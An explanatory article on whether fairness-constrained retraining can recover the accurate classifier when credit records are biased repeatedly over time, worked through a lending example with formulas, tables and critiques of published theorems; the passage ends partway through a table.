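# Can repeated fair classification correct data bias that changes over time?

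## What do biased data, fair classification and retraining mean here?

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning for finding decision rules that are accurate and treat social groups alike in some measurable respect. For example, a lender might train a classifier, a rule with two possible answers, on past applicants' records each year and use it to decide which new applicants get a loan. Suppose the records list some members of one group as defaulters even though they repaid their loans in full. A model trained on those records will underestimate how likely the group's members are to repay. Next year's model, trained on records with the same fault or a worse one, may underestimate it even more.

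Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, pointed out that a fairness requirement can make a model more accurate when the data are wrong, although such requirements are usually believed to reduce accuracy. The requirement can keep the training procedure from following the errors in the file, which can make the model more accurate about the real people. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the idea to bias that enters the data repeatedly. For the lender, the question is whether, and for how many years, it can retrain annually on the faulty file, each time choosing the most accurate model that meets a fairness requirement, and still make the decisions that correct records would have led to.

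Credit records contain errors, and these are unevenly distributed. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021), a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found a dispute flag on 2.8 percent of car loans in majority-Black census tracts and 0.8 percent in majority-White ones. A dispute doesn't prove an error, and it occurs only if the borrower notices the entry and contests it. The gap also shrinks, but remains, when Sandler controls for age, credit score and local income. Credit records can also be incomplete. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) notes that US credit bureaus historically received no data on rent payments, and that only 13 percent of renters had theirs reported in 2025. About 80 percent of renters had no overdue rent, so most of the missing data would reflect well on the renter.

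Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit files of 50 million people and found that scores predict default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They attribute most of this gap to the underlying files, which are often thin; fitting a separate scoring model to each group hardly helped. But noise can make applicants look either more or less risky than they are, so the finding only partly supports the claim that the files make these groups look too risky. None of the three studies measures how often repaid loans are recorded as defaults in one group but not the other, which the theory takes as given.

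### The lender's numbers

Let the lender have 1,000 applicants. The disadvantaged group, written A = 0, is the one with faulty records; it has 200 members, a share of r = 0.2. The other 800 applicants (A = 1) have accurate records. Each applicant has features x, such as income and existing debts, and a label Y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. To keep the arithmetic easy, both groups contain the same mix of people:

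- 40 percent are strong applicants, of whom 90 percent repay
- 20 percent are middling, of whom 60 percent repay
- 40 percent are weak, of whom 30 percent repay

These repayment rates are values of the positive-label probability, η(x, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a), also called the regression function. It is the chance that a person with features x in group a has label 1. The best classifier, h\*, accepts a person when η is at least 1/2, which here means the strong and middling applicants of both groups. It is called Bayes optimal because no other rule based on the same information makes fewer errors. Among the 200 applicants, it accepts 24 who default and refuses 24 who would have repaid. The cut-off of 1/2 treats these two errors as equally bad. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, note that a default costs a lender more than a repaid loan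 earns, so a real lender would set a higher cut-off.

In the biased data, one in three loans repaid by the disadvantaged group is recorded as a default. (The full bias model also allows records to go missing entirely.) The group's recorded repayment rates therefore fall to 60 percent for strong applicants, 40 percent for middling ones and 20 percent for weak ones. A lender that trains a model only for accuracy, and lets it use group membership, will now refuse the group's middling applicants. The table shows what then happens to the real applicants.

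| | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Those who repay, or would if accepted | 120 | 480 |
| Accepted | 80 | 480 |
| Accepted and repay | 72 | 384 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with label 1 whom the classifier accepts. For the lender's model, it is 72/120 (60 percent) in the disadvantaged group and 384/480 (80 percent) in the other. The model therefore violates equal opportunity, which requires these rates to be equal so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this constraint. The model also violates demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates regardless of repayment, because it accepts 80/200 (40 percent) of the disadvantaged group and 480/800 (60 percent) of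 the other.

If the lender accepted the 40 middling applicants it wrongly refused, it would accept 120 of 200 applicants, including 96 of the 120 who would repay, and satisfy both constraints. If it accepted 40 of the weak applicants instead, the acceptance rate would still be 60 percent and demographic parity would hold, but 28 of the 40 new borrowers would default and the true positive rate would reach only 70 percent. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups actually repay at different rates.

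Equal opportunity always allows a perfect predictor, but h\* is not the only classifier that satisfies it. For example, the lender could refuse middling applicants in both groups. The true positive rate would then be 60 percent in each group, but the lender would turn away 96 good borrowers in the group whose records were correct all along. In this theory, the lender chooses the most accurate classifier among those that satisfy the constraint. However, the lender can measure both accuracy and the true positive rate only on the faulty file.

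### Three ways the bias can change over time

In the simplest case, an outside process corrupts the records regardless of what the lender decides. For example, a data supplier might re-match old accounts to borrowers every year and lose some of the disadvantaged group's repayments each time. Sharma and Deshpande model time-varying bias this way, by applying the bias to the data and then applying it again to the result. A round is one application of the bias followed by retraining, and the horizon is the number of rounds considered.

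The bias gets worse over time because it falls on records it has already damaged. If the one-in-three fault affected only new records, the lender would face the same problem each January. When the fault affects the same records twice, the recorded repayment rate of strong applicants falls from 90 percent to 60 and then to 40. A lender training for accuracy alone then refuses the whole group.

Bias can also build up within a single year as an application moves through a pipeline. The application may pass through a broker, an automatic pre-check and an underwriter, and the billing department later records the loan's outcome. If each stage loses or mislabels some of the group's good cases, the errors accumulate in the training file. Sharma and Deshpande use the same equations for this case, with t counting stages instead of years. The practical difference is that the lender knows how many stages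 its pipeline has but not how many years it will keep retraining.

Then there is the case in which the classifier's own decisions create the next round's bias. This is a feedback loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops by the part of the process that a decision affects. Lending can show all five of their types:

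- People whom the lender refused may stop applying, so the group thins out in next year's file.
- A loan can pay for training that makes the borrower better able to repay.
- Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.
- A lender that rates someone as risky may charge more interest, which makes default likelier.
- The lender finds out whether people repay only if it lent to them, a problem known as selective labels.

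Pagan and colleagues find that such loops can reinforce a bias, maintain it, or reduce it. Blattner and Nelson describe a harmful loop in US credit markets, where unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit records later. They suggest calling this "credit score hysteresis".

Data corruption is part of a loop if different decisions by the lender this year would change how next year's file goes wrong. Otherwise it comes from outside, however often the lender retrains. Pagan and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that a model retrained on data that do not depend on its decisions has memory but no feedback. Sharma and Deshpande's results cover only the case without feedback. Sharma's later doctoral thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (2026), lists bias that depends on the model's own earlier performance as a question for future work.

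### Wrong records or changed people

Some of those loops distort the data about borrowers, and others change the borrowers themselves. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) provides terms for this difference. It separates the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, from the observed space, which holds the recorded features that stand in for them. A true outcome can also differ from its record. In an example from *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, so recorded reoffending differs between the groups even if actual reoffending does not.

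The lender's file shows repayment by 80 of 200 people in the disadvantaged group, or 40 percent, against 60 percent in the other. Misrecording could have produced that gap, but so could a real difference, for instance if years of refusals had pushed the group towards more expensive credit and left its members less able to repay. The file might look identical in the two cases, but the right response differs. Suppose the lender lends to the 40 middling applicants. If the records were wrong, 24 of them repay. If the recorded 40 percent was correct, 16 repay and 24 default, and the defaults lower the credit scores of the people the policy was supposed to help. Correcting the file would fix misrecording but would do nothing about a real decline in repayment.

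An analyst usually can't observe the true outcome, so has to assume how the recorded data relate to it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification* compares two such assumptions. Under "We're all equal", the groups do not differ in the true outcome, so any gap in the data comes from how they were recorded. Under "What you see is what you get", the data are accurate. Blum and Stangl's assumption that both groups truly have the same share of positive labels is close to the first. They concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, and defend it with evidence of crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. A lender can check its data a little more easily than a criminologist can. It could compare a sample of supposed defaults with bank statements, though it would learn nothing from this about the people it refused.

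People's actual chances of repaying can also change. η then changes, and h\* may change with it, so a method that restores the first year's best classifier could restore an outdated rule.

### What would count as rectifying the bias

Sharma and Deshpande write that fairness constraints can "implicitly rectify" data bias. They prove a result about recovery, which means that the most accurate fair classifier on the biased data is identical to h\*. A classifier that differs from h\* on even a few applicants has failed to recover it. Recovery is also impossible unless h\* itself satisfies the constraint, which is one reason Blum and Stangl need their assumption about equal groups. After a successful recovery, the lender accepts the right people, but its data still contains the same errors.

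Many people who call for fair lending have equal error rates in mind instead. Equal opportunity requires a lender to refuse the same share of people who would have repaid in each group. Equalized odds, a stricter constraint from Hardt and colleagues, also requires the classifier to accept the same share of defaulters in each group. A lender can meet either standard without recovering h\*, for example by refusing middling applicants in both groups. This leaves everyone who would have repaid either as well off as before or worse off.

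The third possible meaning is that the disadvantaged group ends up better off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) argues that a lending policy should be judged by how it later changes the group's average credit score. The policy it favours grants the group more loans than a profit-maximising bank would, but does not lend to people who are unlikely to benefit. Error rates at the time of the decision are a poor guide to these later effects. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), earlier work showed that when decisions affect people, enforcing fairness in every round can still cause harm in the long run.

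Accuracy can mislead as well. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender may make fewer errors because applicants have become less qualified. In the running example, this happens if the lender starts with h\* and the repayment chance of the disadvantaged group's 80 weak applicants drops from 30 percent to 10. h\* is still the best classifier and still refuses them, but it is now wrong about 8 of them instead of 24. The group's true positive rate rises from 80 percent to 92, because fewer of the people refused could have repaid. Anyone checking equal opportunity would conclude that the lender now favours the disadvantaged group, even though 16 people in that group who could have repaid a loan no longer can.

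## How can a fairness constraint undo bias in a single training set?

Blum and Stangl studied the simplest version of the lender's problem, in which a process unrelated to the lender's decisions damages a single file once. They assume unlimited data, so any mistake in the trained model comes from the bias and not from chance. They proved that, under two conditions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the damaged file is h\*, the best classifier for the real applicants. The lender can therefore find h\* without knowing how the records were damaged or how badly.

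### How the model damages the file

The model first generates true outcomes and then corrupts some of the records:

1. A person belongs to the disadvantaged group with probability r.
2. h\* accepts the same share p of each group, though it may use a different rule for each.
3. A person's true label differs from what h\* predicts with probability δ, which is below 1/2 and the same for everyone. This is the label noise: some good prospects default and some poor ones repay.
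4. A positive record from the disadvantaged group stays in the file with probability β_p, and a negative one with probability β_n.
5. Each of the group's remaining positive records turns negative with probability ν.

Steps 2 and 3 give both groups the same base rate, or share of truly positive cases, q = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. Step 2 allows a different rule for each group, which matters because, as Blum and Stangl point out, if one rule were best for both, the lender could train on the group with accurate records and ignore the faulty ones. Their method is useful when, for example, the same income predicts repayment differently in the two groups.

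The applicants in the running example don't quite fit because their three grades have different amounts of noise, so this version uses two grades with equal noise. In each group, 60 percent are good prospects, of whom 80 percent repay, and 40 percent are poor prospects, of whom 20 percent repay. Then δ = 0.2 and q = 0.56, and h\* accepts the good prospects and refuses the poor ones. The 200 people in the disadvantaged group include 120 good prospects (96 repay) and 80 poor ones (16 repay).

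Now suppose that half of this group's repaid loans are missing from the file, while all its defaults remain, and that half of the remaining repaid loans are wrongly recorded as defaults (β_p = 1/2, β_n = 1 and ν = 1/2). Of the 96 good prospects who repaid, 48 remain in the file. Only 24 of those are recorded as having repaid, and the other 24 are recorded as defaults, along with the 24 who really defaulted. The file therefore holds 72 good prospects, a third of whom are recorded as having repaid, and 72 poor prospects, of whom 4 are recorded as having repaid.

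The same steps give a general formula. Among people in the disadvantaged group with features x, a share η has positive labels. After step 4, the positives that remain amount to β_p η and the negatives to β_n(1 − η). Only a fraction 1 − ν of those positives keep their label, so the positive-label probability in the file is

η̃ = (1 − ν)β_p η / (β_p η + β_n(1 − η)) = (1 − ν)η / ((1 − c)η + c), where c = β_n/β_p.

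Here c = 2, because a default is twice as likely as a repayment to stay in the file. A good prospect's probability of repaying falls from 0.8 to 0.4/1.2, or one third. Nobody in the group now reaches 1/2, so a lender that trains only for accuracy refuses all 200.

### What the damage leaves intact

The formula rises with η, so people who are more likely to repay still look more likely to repay. The file therefore ranks people within the group correctly, but its cut-off is wrong. Sharma and Deshpande show that several other models of data bias also turn η into a fraction of this kind and preserve the ranking. They call this kind of fraction a linear fractional transformation.

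The damage to the file also leaves true positive rates unchanged. Whether a record is damaged depends only on the person's group and outcome, not on income or debts. The 28 repayments still visible in the group (24 good prospects and 4 poor ones) are therefore a random sample of the original 112, and any classifier accepts the same share of the sample as of the whole. For h\*, that share is 24/28 in the file and 96/112 in reality, both about 86 percent. The lender can therefore check equal opportunity correctly using the faulty file.

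The accurate group supplies the missing cut-off. Its records are correct, so departing from h\*, which accepts 86 percent of the people who repay, reduces the lender's accuracy in that group. Equal opportunity requires the lender to reach the same rate in the disadvantaged group. Because the ranking is intact, the lender loses the least accuracy by accepting the good prospects.

This works only if repayments are mislabelled as defaults and never the reverse. If some defaults were recorded as repayments, the measured true positive rate would be a mixture of the real one and the false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters whom the classifier accepts. For h\*, the false positive rate is 27 percent. If one in ten of the group's apparent repayments were really a default, the measured true positive rate of h\* would be about 80 percent in that group and still 86 percent in the other.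 h\* would then seem to violate equal opportunity, and the lender would have to reject it.

### The two conditions

The argument so far assumes that the lender won't sacrifice the accurate group to fit the faulty records. Blum and Stangl's theorem says when this holds. Both of these expressions must be positive:

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)β_p(1 − 2ν) − δβ_n)

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)β_n − δβ_p(1 − 2ν))

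The first expression measures how far positive labels outnumber negative ones among the people whom h\* accepts. The accurate group contributes (1 − r)(1 − 2δ), which is always positive. The disadvantaged group contributes the rest, which is negative if the bias is severe enough. If the total is positive, accepting these people in both groups produces fewer errors on the training set than refusing them in both. Similarly, the second expression measures how far negative labels outnumber positive ones among the people whom h\* refuses.

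The proof needs only these two comparisons because it can rule out every other fair classifier. Suppose a classifier refuses some people whom h\* accepts and also accepts some whom h\* refuses. The lender can reduce errors on the file by shrinking both sets together, without changing the true positive rate, until each group has deviations in only one direction. Equal opportunity then makes the deviation the same size in both groups. The error count changes linearly with that size, so its minimum is at an endpoint, and the best fair classifier is h\*, "refuse everyone" or "accept everyone".

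The table shows the number of errors on the file for two lenders, each with 1,000 applicants and the same bias as before. The disadvantaged group has 200 members at the first lender and 800 at the second.

| | 200 in the disadvantaged group | 800 in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| First expression | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Second expression | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Errors of h\* | 212 | 248 |
| Errors if the lender refuses everyone | 476 | 224 |
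| Errors if the lender accepts everyone | 468 | 552 |
| Errors with no constraint | 188 | 152 |

With the constraint, the first lender recovers h\*. Without it, the lender would have refused everyone in the disadvantaged group, which produces fewer errors than h\* on the file (188 against 212) but more among the real applicants (272 against 200).

The second lender ends up refusing everyone. Without the constraint, it would have refused only the disadvantaged group and made 488 real errors instead of 560. In this model, the constraint does this harm whenever the first condition fails. The disadvantaged group gets no loans either way, and the constraint extends the refusals to the people whose records were correct.

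A small disadvantaged group and low noise protect against this. Blum and Stangl calculate that if r is at most 1/4 and δ is below 1/3, recovery works for any survival probabilities above zero and any ν below 1. The first lender is in this range, so it would recover h\* even if nearly every repaid loan in the group appeared as a default. If outcomes were noisier, with δ at 0.45 and the same bias, the first expression would be −0.01 and the lender would refuse everyone.

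Losing records of repayments and defaults at the same rate makes both conditions easier to meet, because the faulty records carry less weight. If nine in ten of the second lender's remaining records from the disadvantaged group were lost at random, its first expression would rise to about 0.10 and the lender would recover h\*. With unlimited data, the records left would still be enough to rank the group's applicants.

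### A proof by cut-offs

Sharma and Deshpande reached the same conditions by another route, which is easier to extend. They use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that acts as a price on the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. For a given price, the best classifier accepts people whose η reaches a cut-off, with a separate cut-off for each group:

- disadvantaged group: t_0 = 1 / (1 + (1 − 2ν)/c + λ/(β_n r q))
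- other group: t_1 = 1 / (2 − λ/((1 − r)q))

Raising λ lowers the first cut-off and raises the second. For the first lender, λ = 0 gives cut-offs of 1 and 0.5, so it refuses the whole disadvantaged group. At λ = 0.112 the cut-offs are 0.50 and 0.57. Since η is either 0.2 or 0.8 for every applicant, any cut-off between those values produces the same decisions as h\*. Any λ between 0.028 and 0.336 therefore gives the same decisions.

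In general, each group has a range of prices that put its cut-off between δ and 1 − δ. The two ranges overlap exactly when both conditions hold. If they don't overlap, no price leads to h\*, so the conditions are necessary. The second lender needs a price above 0.112 for the disadvantaged group and below 0.084 for the other, so no price works for both.

To show that the conditions are sufficient, Sharma and Deshpande rule out every alternative to h\*. The conditions exclude fairness penalty weights that make both cut-offs so low that the lender accepts everyone, or so high that it refuses everyone. If only one cut-off leaves the middle range, or the two leave it in opposite directions, the true positive rates differ and the classifier violates equal opportunity.

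Sharma and Deshpande present their proof that the conditions are necessary as a strengthening of the original theorem. Blum and Stangl had already remarked that their theorem was tight, because "refuse everyone" does best when the first condition fails and "accept everyone" does best when the second fails. The advantage of the newer proof is that it works with cut-offs on η, so it isn't limited to two grades of applicant.

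### Other constraints, and reweighting

Besides equal opportunity, Blum and Stangl considered equalized odds, demographic parity, calibration and reweighting, which counts some records more heavily instead of constraining the classifier. The table shows which of these interventions can recover h\* and includes one correction to their account of demographic parity.

| | Repaid loans missing | Repaid loans mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
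|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under a condition | Only if repayments and defaults go missing at the same rate |

Equalized odds fails because it also compares false positive rates, which mislabelling distorts. In the two-grade example, h\* accepts 27 percent of the true defaulters in each group. In the training data, 116 people in the disadvantaged group are labelled as defaulters, and h\* accepts 48 of them, or 41 percent. Many of those 48 actually repaid their loans. The stricter constraint therefore rules out h\*, the classifier the lender wants, even though h\* satisfies it on the true labels.

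Demographic parity can rule out h\* when records go missing unevenly. The file contains 72 good and 72 poor prospects from the disadvantaged group, so h\* accepts 50 percent of that group's records and 60 percent of the other group's. Blum and Stangl give a simpler counterexample, in which the labels have no noise and h\* accepts half of each group. After half of the disadvantaged group's positive records are lost, h\* accepts only a third of that group's remaining records.

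Sharma and Deshpande nevertheless published a theorem in 2024 that supposedly gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery under demographic parity. Blum and Stangl's counterexample meets those conditions, but recovery is impossible there, so the theorem is false. The proof mistakenly computes acceptance rates over the group's original members instead of the records that remain.

Sharma's thesis of August 2026 restricts the theorem to the case β_p = β_n. This removes the problem, because when positive and negative records disappear at the same rate, the group's mix of positive and negative records doesn't change. The revised first condition is (1 − 2δ)(1 − r) − r(1 − 2(1 − δ)(1 − ν)) > 0, and the second always holds, so neither depends on the common value β. Since removing the group's records also reduces its weight in the training set, the first condition is stricter than necessary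 when β is below 1.

The revised theorem also corrects Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity is inadequate for mislabelling as well. Changing a label does not change who is in the training set, so h\* still accepts equal shares of both groups. If mislabelling is the only problem, demographic parity can recover h\*.

For a yes-or-no classifier, calibration requires that the people it accepts have the same repayment rate in each group, and likewise the people it refuses. Blum and Stangl state that calibration can amplify the effect of missing positives and do worse than no intervention. The two-grade lender shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the group's repaid loans are missing but none are mislabelled. Of the 72 good prospects on file, 48 appear as repaid, so a lender training for accuracy alone accepts them and arrives at h\*. However, accepted applicants now seem to repay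 67 percent of the time in one group and 80 percent in the other, so a calibration requirement would exclude h\*.

Reweighting works well if the lender knows the type of bias. For missing repayments, Blum and Stangl multiply the penalty for refusing someone with a positive record by 1/β, where β is the share of the group's repaid loans that survived. If half are missing, each remaining one counts double, and the weighted errors match the true ones on average. The lender can estimate β from the accurate group, because the model assumes equal base rates. For mislabelling, a different factor,

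(1 − q(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − q)),

makes the weighted shares of positives equal. Neither correction needs the disadvantaged group to be small.

With both kinds of bias, matching the shares may change nothing. In Blum and Stangl's example, there is no label noise and a quarter of the group repays. Two thirds of the defaults are missing from the file, and half of the repayments are recorded as defaults. Out of 800 people, the file keeps 200 real defaults, 100 correct repayments and 100 repayments recorded as defaults. A quarter of the records are still positive, as in reality, so the method leaves the weights unchanged. But only half of the people in the file who repaid are recorded as having done so, so accepting them and refusing them give the same accuracy on the biased data. With slightly more bias, refusing them would give higher accuracy. Equal opportunity recovers h\* here for any r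 below 1.

### Looser assumptions about the applicants

The theorem requires the same noise δ for everyone. Sharma and Deshpande relax this to Massart noise, which may vary from person to person as long as it never exceeds some δ below 1/2. The same two conditions are still sufficient, but no longer always necessary.

This covers the original three-grade lender. Strong, middling and weak applicants repay 90, 60 and 30 percent of the time, so their noise levels are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the bound is δ = 0.4. With the original one-in-three fault, the two expressions are 0.12 and about 0.25, so the lender recovers h\*. On the file, h\* makes 264 errors, while refusing middling applicants in both groups makes 288. Unconstrained training makes only 256, by refusing middling applicants only in the disadvantaged group. The lender would still recover h\* until five in six repaid loans were misrecorded,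 so the fault could affect the same records more than once before recovery failed.

Sharma and Deshpande's version needs an assumption they don't state. They assume equal acceptance rates and equal base rates, and conclude that h\* satisfies equal opportunity, but this doesn't follow when noise varies. If h\* accepts half of each group, and the noise is 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, both base rates are 50 percent but the true positive rates are 90 and 80 percent. The theorem holds if one also assumes that h\* satisfies equal opportunity. It does in the example of the three-grade lender, where the two groups contain the same mix of people.

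Many real applicants are close calls, with η near 1/2, but both kinds of noise require a gap there. Sharma and Deshpande try to handle these cases with a classifier that may abstain, for instance by passing a case to a human, at a fixed penalty δ. The best such classifier rejects when η is at most δ, accepts when it is at least 1 − δ, and abstains in between. They claim that, under the same two conditions, the best equal-opportunity classifier on the biased file agrees with the abstaining classifier wherever the abstaining classifier makes a decision. They assume that the abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on.

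The proof, however, assumes that no one falls in the abstention band. If some people do, the result can fail even on clean data. Suppose the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, and strong, middling and weak applicants repay 80, 60 and 20 percent of the time. One group has 40 strong and 20 weak applicants. The other has 400 strong, 300 middling and 200 weak. The abstaining classifier decides on everyone except the middling applicants, and among the people it decides on, it accepts eight ninths of those who repay in each group. An ordinary classifier must also decide on the middling applicants, and accepting them is the most accurate choice. That raises the larger group's true positive rate to 93 percent. To restore equality, the lender can either refuse about 33 middling applicants, which adds about 7 errors, or accept about 7 weak applicants from the smaller group, which adds 4. The second option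 adds fewer errors, so the lender accepts people whom the abstaining classifier refuses. The same happens if the data contain a very small amount of bias.

The last extension drops the assumption that the lender can use any rule it likes. Many lenders use a simple scorecard or a linear formula, and the best rule of that type may not be a cut-off on η. Sharma and Deshpande consider an arbitrary hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the lender chooses. They require the best rule in the class to satisfy equal opportunity and to be ε-robust, which means that it remains the best when each group's η changes slightly, by a transformation within ε of no change. λ can cancel part of the bias, and if the remaining bias is small enough, robustness ensures that the best rule stays the best despite it.

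The 2024 theorem allowed β_p to be anywhere from 1 − ε to 1 + ε times β_n. Sharma's thesis now requires them to be equal here too. Robustness protects against changed labels but not against the changed mix of people that unequal survival produces. The remaining condition amounts to ν ≤ ε + ε(1 − r)/(rβ). With r = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and no missing records, fair training can correct the mislabelling of up to a quarter of the group's repayments. This is much weaker than the guarantee for unrestricted rules, and it would not cover the running example, where one in three repayments is mislabelled.

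### If the groups really differ

All these results hold only if h\* satisfies equal opportunity on the true data. Blum and Stangl ensure this by assuming equal base rates. When base rates differ, h\* usually has different true positive rates in the two groups, even if the noise is the same.

Suppose the disadvantaged group in the two-grade example really has 80 good prospects and 120 poor ones. Then 88 of its members repay, and h\* accepts 64 of those 88, or 73 percent, against 86 percent in the other group. Since the bias preserves true positive rates, h\* violates equal opportunity on every version of the file, even a perfectly accurate one, so training under that constraint cannot recover h\* with any amount of data. With accurate records, the best fair classifier accepts all the good prospects plus about 57 of the group's poor ones, of whom about 46 will default. It makes 34 more errors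 than h\*.

h\* can still satisfy the constraint if the features predict repayment perfectly, because it then accepts everyone who repays in both groups, whatever the base rates. The lender could also tolerate a small gap between the true positive rates, since Sharma and Deshpande note that the bias preserves approximate fairness as well as exact fairness. But in this example the tolerance would have to be 13 percentage points to allow h\*, which would also let faulty records lower the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by as much.

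Other researchers reply that the loss of accuracy attributed to fairness constraints may come from biased training data or from testing on imperfect data. Sharma's thesis attributes this view to Blum and Stangl's paper and three other works: *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) by Michael Wick and colleagues, *Is There a Trade-off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2020) by Sanghamitra Dutta and colleagues, and *Does Enforcing Fairness Mitigate Biases Caused by Subpopulation Shift?* (2021) by Subha Maity and colleagues. The first lender's numbers fit this view. When its models are tested on the faulty file, fairness appears to add 24 errors, but it actually prevents 72.

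The reply shows that a loss measured on suspect data is poor evidence of a real loss. It doesn't show that the base rates are equal, which can't be determined from the file alone. Sharma suggests estimating the bias from a clean validation set, a sample of records known to be correct. The lender could use the same sample to compare the groups' true repayment rates.

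## What happens to the data when the bias is applied round after round?

Blum and Stangl's process damages the file once. Sharma and Deshpande extend it to t rounds by running the process again on the file it has already damaged. In round i:

1. A record from the disadvantaged group whose current label is positive stays in the file with probability β_p,i.
2. If it stays, its label turns negative with probability ν_i.
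3. A record whose current label is negative stays in the file with probability β_n,i.

The three probabilities may change from one round to the next, but within a round they are the same for everyone in the group.

The process depends on the current label, so a repaid loan mislabelled as a default faces the same risks from then on as a real default. In this model, no later round restores the correct label.

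### Three years of damage

The three-grade lender has 200 applicants from the disadvantaged group, of whom 120 repay and 80 default. Suppose a different fault strikes their records each year:

- In year 1, a third of the repaid loans turn into listed defaults (ν_1 = 1/3).
- In year 2, half of the loans still listed as repaid drop out of the file (β_p,2 = 1/2).
- In year 3, a quarter of the listed defaults drop out, and a quarter of the listed repayments turn into defaults (β_n,3 = 3/4 and ν_3 = 1/4).

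The last three columns of the table give the repayment rate that the file shows for each grade of applicant.

| After year | Repaid, listed as repaid | Repaid, listed as default | Really defaulted | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 80 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 37.5% | 23.1% | 10.7% |

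Three shares describe the state of the file after t rounds. The kept share k_t is the fraction of original positives that still have a positive label, the flipped share f_t is the fraction of original positives that remain with a negative label, and the negative share n_t is the fraction of original negatives that remain. After year 3 they are 30/120 = 1/4, 40/120 = 1/3 and 60/80 = 3/4. In general:

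- k_t is the product of β_p,i(1 − ν_i) over all rounds
- n_t is the product of β_n,i over all rounds
- f_t is the sum, over each round i, of k_{i−1} × β_p,i ν_i × (β_n,i+1 × … × β_n,t), with k_0 = 1

Each term of f_t covers the loans that changed label in one round. Such a loan had to keep its correct label until that round, survive the round and change label, and then survive every later round as a listed default. In the example, year 1 contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 and year 3 contributes (2/3 × 1/2) × 1/4 = 1/12, for a total of 1/3.

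The order of the faults affects f_t but not the other two shares. If year 3's fault had come first and year 1's last, the file would still contain 30 correctly listed repayments and 60 real defaults, but it would have 45 mislabelled loans instead of 40, because the listed defaults would have dropped out before any loans were mislabelled.

Any sequence of rounds has the same effect as one larger round with β_p = k_t + f_t, β_n = n_t and ν = f_t/(k_t + f_t). For the three years above, β_p = 7/12, β_n = 3/4 and ν = 4/7. The bias mislabelled at most a third of the listed repayments in any one year, but by the end the file lists more than half of the remaining repaid loans as defaults.

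Because of this equivalence, facts about a single round also hold for many rounds. For example, every classifier's true positive rate, measured on the file, is still correct. Whether the lender can still recover h\* therefore depends on how severe the combined bias has become.

### Why the ranking survives

Counting what remains of the positives and negatives gives the disadvantaged group's positive-label probability in the file after t rounds:

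η̃_t = k_t η / ((k_t + f_t)η + n_t(1 − η))

This is a fraction of the same kind as the single-round formula. Sharma and Deshpande's Proposition 11 states it as η̃_t = η/(Rη + S). Here S is the product of c_i/(1 − ν_i) over all rounds, with c_i = β_n,i/β_p,i, which is the same as n_t/k_t. R is equal to (k_t + f_t − n_t)/k_t, though they write it as a sum over rounds. They prove the formula by induction, and the step from one round to the next is easiest to see with reciprocals:

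1/η̃_t = (1 − c_t)/(1 − ν_t) + [c_t/(1 − ν_t)] × 1/η̃_{t−1}

Each round multiplies the reciprocal for everyone in the group by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, so the order of people within the group can't change. In year 3 of the example, the multiplier is 1 and the constant is 1/3. The reciprocal for strong applicants therefore rises from 7/3 to 8/3, which corresponds to the fall from 42.9 to 37.5 percent in the table.

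Sharma and Deshpande reach the same conclusion using a general test for fractions of the form (Pη + Q)/(Rη + S). Their paper and Sharma's thesis both print P = 0 here, which would give everyone in the group a probability of zero. The correct value is P = 1, and with it the formula passes the test.

### Where the probabilities end up

If the parameters stay constant, each round multiplies the reciprocal by c/(1 − ν), which equals β_n/(β_p(1 − ν)). This multiplier is the chance that a negative record stays in the data, divided by the chance that a positive record stays and keeps its label.

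If some mislabelling occurs and negative records last at least as long as correctly labelled positive ones (c ≥ 1 − ν), the reciprocal grows without limit and the biased probability tends to 0 for everyone in the group. This happens with the lender's original one-in-three fault, which loses no records, so c = 1 and the multiplier is 1.5.

If c is below 1 − ν, the multiplier is below 1 and the reciprocal settles down. The biased probability of everyone with any chance of repaying then tends to

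(1 − ν − c)/(1 − c).

For example, a data supplier might delete half of the group's listed defaults every year and mislabel one in ten of its listed repayments. Then β_n = 0.5, β_p = 1 and ν = 0.1, and the limit is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The table compares the repayment rates in the file under each fault.

| Round | Strong, original fault | Middling, original fault | Weak, original fault | Strong, defaults deleted | Middling, defaults deleted | Weak, defaults deleted |
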